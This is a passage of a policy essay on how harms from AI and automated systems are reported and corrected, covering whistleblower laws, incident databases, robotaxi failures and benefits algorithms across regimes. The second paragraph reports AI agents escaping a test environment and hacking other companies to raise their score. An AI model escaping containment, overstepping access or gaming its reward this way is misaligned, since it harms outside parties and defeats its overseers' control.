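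Large open letters give employees some protection, because a company cannot easily dismiss hundreds of people. They also show each signatory how many colleagues agree. In a 2026 letter on military uses of AI, employees of Google and OpenAI wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Kuran's citizens also did not know what others really thought, and hid their dislike of a regime because everyone else seemed to support it.

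The largest such letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Signatories had to prove where they worked. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to get a higher score. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook even Altman and that OpenAI paused model training.

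The letter is weak evidence that employees can safely defy their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It was addressed to the government and concerned what future systems might do. An employee who reveals that her company's current product is hurting people takes a much greater risk, usually alone.

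### Whistleblower protection

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has protected some of these employees since 1 January 2026. A developer of the most powerful models may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter.

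The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk means one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A member of ChatGPT's tone team who reported that the chatbot was encouraging delusions in individual users would probably not qualify. She might have some protection under California's general whistleblower law if she reasonably believed the company was breaking a law.

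The European Union's rules cover more people. Article 87 of its AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report to an authority without telling the company first, and under certain conditions can go to the press. But they too are protected only when they report a breach of the law, and sycophancy is not in itself a breach of the AI Act.

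### Legal pressure on outside critics

Outside critics of AI companies have no employer to fear, but they can face expensive legal demands. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small organisation that supported SB 53. Calvin said the company was demanding his private messages about the bill, which was then before the legislature. The Midas Project, a watchdog run by Tyler Johnston, received a demand for its communications about OpenAI's restructuring plan, including those with journalists and former employees. Several other non-profits also received subpoenas.

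OpenAI sent the subpoenas in its court battle with Elon Musk, one of its founders. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was behind them. Both groups said that Musk did not fund them. Subpoenas are normal in American lawsuits, and Encode had chosen to take a position in this one, but this explains why OpenAI asked about funding better than why it demanded messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not look good, and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

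Calvin and Johnston publicised the demands, so the pressure did not silence them. Its effect on others is unknown, because groups that decide not to criticise a company leave no record of that decision.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, recruited about 1,500 volunteers to install a browser add-on that recorded which posts Instagram showed them. In 2021 Facebook, which owned Instagram, told the group that it was breaking the terms of use. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. It closed the project and deleted the data because it could not afford to fight such a large company. Facebook denied threatening a lawsuit and said that the add-on collected information about people who had not agreed to it. The privacy concern had some basis, since volunteers' feeds contain other people's posts. But the company had the power to stop people from comparing what its own ranking system showed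 them.

### Duties to hear complaints and report harm

Laws can reduce a company's control over what happens to a complaint. The table lists the main duties under the AI Act and SB 53. Under the AI Act, a "high-risk" system is used for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring, credit, education or public benefits, or as a safety component of certain products.

| Provision | Who may report or ask | To whom | What must follow | What the public sees |
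|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73: serious incidents | The provider of a high-risk system, which must report | The national market surveillance authority | The provider investigates and corrects the fault; the authority takes appropriate measures within seven days | The article requires no publication |
| Article 85: complaints | Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the act | The same authority | The authority takes the complaint into account in its supervision | The article requires no publication |
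| Article 86: explanation | A person whom a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects | The organisation that made the decision | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing; the answer goes to that person |
| Article 87: whistleblowers | Workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work | The company, an authority or, under conditions, the public | An acknowledgement within seven days and, usually, a reply within three months | Nothing, unless the person goes public |
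| SB 53: critical safety incidents | The developer, which must report, and any member of the public | California's Office of Emergency Services | The office reviews developers' reports and may review the public's | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |

Article 73 normally gives a provider 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread breach of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 also allows 15 days, but if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours.

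SB 53's duties are already in force, but Europe's are only partly so. Articles 73, 85, 86 and 87 of the AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 73 and 86 were not postponed, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until those rules apply. Articles 85 and 87 are useful sooner because they also cover breaches of the parts of the act that already apply, such as its bans on certain practices.

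Few of the failures described so far would have triggered these duties. Article 86 probably wouldn't have covered the woman with the debt letter. The act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that reclaim public benefits, but its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt's averaging formula was that kind of rule. A general chatbot like ChatGPT isn't normally a high-risk system. A separate article, in force since August 2025, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. It could cover a death connected with a chatbot, but not flattery that only misled people.

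SB 53 excludes even more, because a critical safety incident must involve a death, an injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not count. If nobody had been hurt, even OpenAI's escaped agents would qualify only under the deception clause.

Both laws also rely on the company to recognise a serious incident from what it has seen. Altman received the strange emails in March 2025, but a reporting deadline that runs from when a provider becomes aware of a serious incident would not have started then, because nobody had yet connected the emails with harm. A company that doesn't search its conversations for signs of distress has less to report than one that does, which gives companies an incentive not to look. The Australian departments that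 avoided asking for a final legal opinion on Robodebt had a similar incentive.

Article 85 and SB 53's public channel partly make up for this, because an affected person or a relative can complain directly to an authority. Neither guarantees the complainant a decision or alerts other victims to the complaint. China's rules give users a similar right to complain but don't require companies to publish what the complaints are about. If regulators published the number of complaints about each system by type of harm and month, researchers could pool the reports and test whether one system or group of users was producing more than its share.

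## What a comparison of political regimes can show

If suppressing complaints makes harm from AI last longer, failures should take longer to correct in censored countries than in open ones. A comparison of failures collected from both would miss those that stay hidden, which are probably most common where complaining is most dangerous.

### What incident catalogues can count

Three public catalogues list AI failures worldwide: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (an independent collection), and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. All three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which used them to study harm to children. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives AIAAIC's counts by country as of January 2025. The last column divides those counts by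 population.

| Country | Entries | Share of all entries | Entries per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 0.9 |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 0.04 |

These numbers depend on two things that nobody has measured separately:

entries = harms × share of harms that reach the catalogue.

The United States has eight times as many entries in the catalogue as China. It may have eight times as many harms, or each American harm may be eight times as likely to be recorded. China could even have twice as many harms as the United States, if each were one-sixteenth as likely to be recorded.

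An eightfold difference in that likelihood would not be surprising. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. The early ones resemble the first steps in correcting a harm, but the database also has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If 70% of American harms and 50% of Chinese harms passed each filter, 11.8% and 1.6% would pass all six, so the filters alone would produce a 7.5-fold difference.

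Censorship is only one reason a harm might go unrecorded. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database receives only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, almost all from English-language reports. Often a single prolific volunteer submits many of the reports on an incident, and one such volunteer described stopping when the articles became repetitive or time ran out. Language probably also explains why the sample of 42,853 news articles about AI in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) includes 4,957 from India and 936 from Nigeria, but only 549 from China.

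A company's fame also affects how many incidents are recorded against it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI has so many users that it may in fact cause more harm than most companies, but reporters also watch it more closely than they watch a provincial lender.

### Driverless cars in California and China

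Comparing one technology in two places removes some of these difficulties. Driverless taxis are a good choice because their failures happen on public roads, where other people can see them.

Alphabet's Waymo runs robotaxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reports 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. Waymo took its cars off freeways, filed a software recall with the federal safety regulator, and later resumed freeway rides. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans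 Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, a passing driver filmed this, and the video spread widely.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed their "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that similar incidents had happened on 18 May. The DMV therefore had months of evidence about construction zones. The famous video, which was about something else, may have sped up the decision, but the DMV didn't need it to discover the fault.

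The failure in Wuhan, in central China, was easier to notice. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of main roads. People rang the traffic police, and videos showed other cars running into the back of the stalled ones. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours on a 20-minute journey while his calls to customer service went unanswered. 凤凰网 reported that another passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly and was cut off each time.

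The police announced a suspected system failure within hours, and by the next day the service had stopped across the city. Later in April the government stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide. The public learned of the freeze from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and three ministries did not immediately answer questions about it, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. In June officials finished drafting a mandatory national standard that requires a car to cope by itself when it loses its connection, which is the fault 凤凰网 blames for the outage.

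| | Waymo in California | Apollo Go in Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the failure public | A passing driver, for the highway patrol incident | Passengers and other drivers |
| What outsiders could learn | The recall filing, and the DMV's reasons and conditions | A short police statement and passengers' accounts |
| What censors removed | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Apparently little about the outage, though they had suppressed news of earlier car crashes |
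| How the authorities acted | A freeway ban after six days, but almost six months after the similar incidents in May | A national freeze on new permits within weeks |

China responded more quickly and broadly than San Francisco. The outages differed, but San Francisco had a fairly similar one in December 2025, when a power cut disabled the traffic lights and Waymo's cars blocked roads and emergency vehicles. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that San Francisco held a public hearing in March, where the city's emergency chief complained that her staff had to move the cars themselves. Waymo updated its software and kept expanding.

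California was better at telling people what had happened. A Wuhan transport official promised on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. Five months later, when passengers could again order cars in some suburban districts, Apollo Go still hadn't disclosed the specific cause or how it had repaired the system, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

American disclosure has gaps as well. Since 2021, federal rules have required companies to report crashes of automated cars, but not near misses, such as a car driving between road workers without hitting anyone. A company can also hold back part of the evidence. When the DMV suspended Cruise, a rival of Waymo, in 2023, it said Cruise had not initially disclosed all the video of an accident in which a woman was badly hurt, according to InsideEVs.

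An outsider can divide Waymo's reported crashes by its mileage to get a rough accident rate. For Apollo Go, only the mileage is available: more than 390 million kilometres by the end of October 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). The Star's *How safe are driverless cars in China?* (2024), reprinted from the *New York Times*, reported that the Chinese government had issued no statistics on accidents involving driverless cars or assisted driving.

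The same article reports that a car with assisted driving crashed in Shanxi province in April 2024. A woman who said her husband, brother and son had died in the crash posted videos asking for an investigation. Her posts disappeared, as did a business magazine's long article about the technology. That May, Apollo Go denied that its cars were obstructing traffic and went to the police over the complaints, according to a headline on the technology site DoNews.

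Then in March 2025 a Xiaomi car crashed in Anhui province and killed three students, and this time the news spread quickly. The Star's *China delays plans for mass production of self-driving cars after accident* (2025) dates the regulators' new caution from this crash. By December they had approved only two of nine carmakers' plans to sell self-driving cars, both with tight restrictions. State television tested 36 models and found that just under half could safely avoid a truck near roadworks at night.

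This sequence supports the main hypothesis better than the Wuhan outage does. Wuhan is a weak test because a hundred cars blocking main roads are impossible to hide. Officials could have ordered the same tests after the 2024 crash, but they seem to have become cautious only once news of a crash had got past the censors. Perhaps they were already worried and would have slowed the carmakers down anyway.

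### South Africa, India and Russia

Most governments are less open than California's or less restrictive than China's, and some are open in one respect and restrictive in another.

South Africa introduced a small monthly grant in 2020 for people with almost no income. Software checks each application against government databases and the applicant's bank account. Anyone who received more than 624 rand in a month could fail the bank check, even if the money was a loan. A woman who borrowed 700 rand from her sister for a funeral would appear to have too much income for the grant. She could appeal but not submit new evidence, so the appeal would repeat the mistake.

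By June 2020 the grants agency had admitted that outdated records had led it to reject people who might qualify. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a movement of grant recipients and their supporters, took the government to court in 2023. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour and found the online-only application and the broad definition of income unconstitutional. The government sought to appeal, which suspends such an order. Even with free newspapers, organised complainants and independent judges, South Africa took 55 months to go from the agency's admission to a first ruling.

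In the Indian state of Telangana, a system called Samagra Vedika combined official records to decide who was too well off for subsidised food. It confused people with similar names. One family lost its ration card because the software took the husband, a rickshaw puller, for a car owner. Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million cards between 2014 and 2019, often without notice, and people found out when a shop turned them away.

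The activist S. Q. Masood went to court, and in April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancelled cards in person. By July officials had checked 205,734 of the people who applied and found 15,471 of them eligible, or 7.5%. If that rate held for all the cancelled cards, about 140,000 households would have wrongly lost their food. The rate may not hold, because people who knew they were ineligible had less reason to apply, and the poorest may never have heard of the recheck.

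Unlike with these systems, the best-known case against Moscow's facial recognition concerns a correct match. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found a picture of him online, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for demonstrating without notice. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to freedom of expression and private life.

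Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, since Russian law didn't require them to keep a record of it. The European court accepted that they had because nothing else explained how they had found him so fast. It awarded him €9,800 in damages. But by then Russia had left the court's jurisdiction and passed a law against carrying out its recent judgments, and the cameras stayed in use.

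Russian authorities did correct one wrong match. Alexander Tsvetkov, a scientist who studied rivers and lakes, spent about ten months in detention in 2023 after software found a 55% resemblance between his face and a sketch of a suspect in murders two decades earlier. His colleagues, who could show that he had been on an expedition at the time, campaigned publicly. A member of the president's human rights council raised the case with Vladimir Putin, and the authorities soon released Tsvetkov. Putin could take credit for freeing one innocent man, whereas accepting Glukhin's complaint would have meant giving up a way to find protesters.

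### Eleven cases side by side

The table lists these cases alongside earlier ones. Each delay starts at the first prominent public warning unless the entry gives another starting point.

| System and operator | Regime | First warning | Time to correction | Who forced it | Redress | Treatment of complainants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australian government | Democracy | News reports, December 2016 | 34 months | Two women who sued | Refunds, then compensation | Officials gave one critic's details to the press |
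| Childcare benefits, Dutch tax authority | Democracy | Ombudsman, August 2017 | 26 months | Members of parliament, reporters, a new court ruling | At least €30,000 each, slowly | Long disputes with the authority that had accused them |
| Exam grades, English regulator | Democracy | Parliamentary committee, July 2020 | 4 days from results | Students and parents | The higher grade | Free to protest |
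| Grant checks, South African agency | Democracy | The agency's admission, June 2020 | 55 months to a ruling, then an appeal | Think tank and recipients | Delayed by the appeal | Free to organise and sue |
| Food rations, Telangana | Disputed | Families turned away at shops, from about 2016 | About 6 years to a recheck | An activist and the Supreme Court | Cards restored to some | Had to prove they were poor |
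| Flattery in ChatGPT, OpenAI | Democracy | Users' posts, April 2025 | Days | Users, perhaps also the company's own data | None for most users | Free to complain |
| Freeway driving, Waymo | Democracy | Incidents in April and May 2026 | Almost 6 months from May to the ban | State regulator | Not applicable; no injuries | Free to publish |
| Delivery deadlines, Chinese platforms | Authoritarian | Magazine, September 2020 | 1 day for a concession, 5 years for most fines | Press, then regulators | Patchy | Police detained organisers |
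| Red health codes, Henan officials | Authoritarian | Depositors, June 2022 | About 10 days | Depositors, press, higher authorities | Gradual repayment after a protest | Unidentified men beat protesters |
| Stalled taxis, Apollo Go | Authoritarian | Calls to police, March 2026 | 1 day to a halt; repair undisclosed | Failure on public roads | Free rides and vouchers for one passenger | No known punishment |
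| Facial recognition, Moscow police | Authoritarian | Arrest in August 2019 | None | Nobody | Damages that Russia refuses to pay | Arrest and fine |

Even filling in the regime column requires judgement. India holds competitive elections, but the V-Dem project, which rates political systems, classifies it as an electoral autocracy, and Freedom House rates it partly free.

Correction took anywhere from days to years in both democracies and China, so its speed doesn't follow the type of regime. The kind of AI system seems to matter more. All four benefits systems took more than two years to correct, and admitting the fault would have been expensive in each case. A halted taxi service also loses revenue, but it doesn't owe years of arrears to people it had accused of cheating.

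The treatment of complainants varies more with the type of regime. The Chinese and Russian authorities detained people for organising or protesting. In the democratic cases, the worst known act against a critic was Australia's release of a woman's personal information. Courts that could rule against the government also appear mostly in the democracies, though they usually acted late and only after somebody had the money and patience to sue.

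### Why eleven cases prove little

These cases became public, and a failure in a censored country has to be unusually visible or embarrassing to do so. The effect on a comparison can be large. Imagine 100 faults in each of two countries, with these invented delays:

| | Faults that become public | Faults that stay hidden | True average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 80, corrected after 24 months | 20, corrected after 60 months | 31 months |
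| Censored country | 10, corrected after 1 month | 90, corrected after 60 months | 54 months |

Faults in the censored country last nearly twice as long, but someone who studied only the public cases would conclude that it corrects faults 24 times as fast. The quick Chinese corrections could be a similarly skewed sample.

The systems compared also differ between regimes. All the benefits systems are from countries with elections, but Chinese local governments also check applicants for Dibao, the low-income benefit, against bank, property and vehicle records, and could easily confuse two people with the same name, as Telangana did. The comparison may have no Chinese benefits case because the checks are better, because officials quietly correct the mistakes, or because families have no way to make the problem known. Public information is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

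State capacity, meaning a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, also makes it harder to isolate the effect of regime type. A city that controls permits, roads and police can clear away a fleet overnight, whatever its attitude to the press. South Africa's agency relied on poor databases, which would have produced wrong refusals under any type of regime. Courts are another separate influence. England reversed its exam grades before any court had ruled, whereas litigation was decisive in Australia, so calling both countries democracies hides this difference. A fair comparison would need countries where these features don't occur together, such as Singapore, which has a very capable state and strict limits on protest.

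### A study that would do better

Researchers should start from a list of systems in use instead of a list of scandals. They could choose every automated benefits check in 40 countries, or every driverless fleet, and follow each one whether or not it makes the news. For each fault they would record four dates: when the harm began, when the operator first had evidence of it, when the public found out, and when the operator fixed it. A fault that hasn't been fixed would be recorded as lasting at least as long as it has so far, because leaving it out would make countries that are slow to fix faults look faster than they are.

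A comparison of regimes would also need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on complaints or the press. Research on natural disasters has one. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compared German news about landslides with two disaster databases. About 46% of the landslides in the news were in the Global North, compared with 14% and 24% in the databases. Hospital admissions and insurance claims could provide such a measure for driverless cars. For benefits, inspectors could recheck a random sample of decisions by hand.

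Comparing regimes would be easier if the AI system were the same in each. Apollo Go began road tests with partners in Switzerland in June 2026 and in London in July, and it also operates in Abu Dhabi. Its similar cars will therefore run in places with very different disclosure rules and risks for people who complain. Researchers could compare how many insurance claims per million kilometres turn into public reports in each place. Traffic and local versions of the software would still differ, but these differences would be much smaller than those between a benefits formula and a taxi.

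Changes within one country would be useful too. Suppose that a province tightens censorship and the average delay for faults there rises from 10 to 18 months, while in a similar province without the change it rises from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is

(18 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 6 months.

This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences in wealth, courts and capacity if the two provinces would otherwise have followed the same trend. But governments often tighten censorship during a crisis, and a crisis can delay repairs by itself.

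Such a study would have to be large. Delays vary so much that researchers would compare their logarithms. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the delay at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / (ln 2)²

faults, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the delay. With σ = 2, a reasonable guess for delays that run from days to years, n is about 130.

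Getting access would be the hardest part. A government that punishes people for complaining about an algorithm is unlikely to let foreign researchers recheck its decisions, and one that agreed might well be more open than its neighbours in other ways. Foreign regulators can at least demand full records from Chinese companies that want to operate abroad. Inside China, the best hope is probably an official body that checks decisions for its own purposes, as the environment ministry did with air pollution, and then publishes the results.
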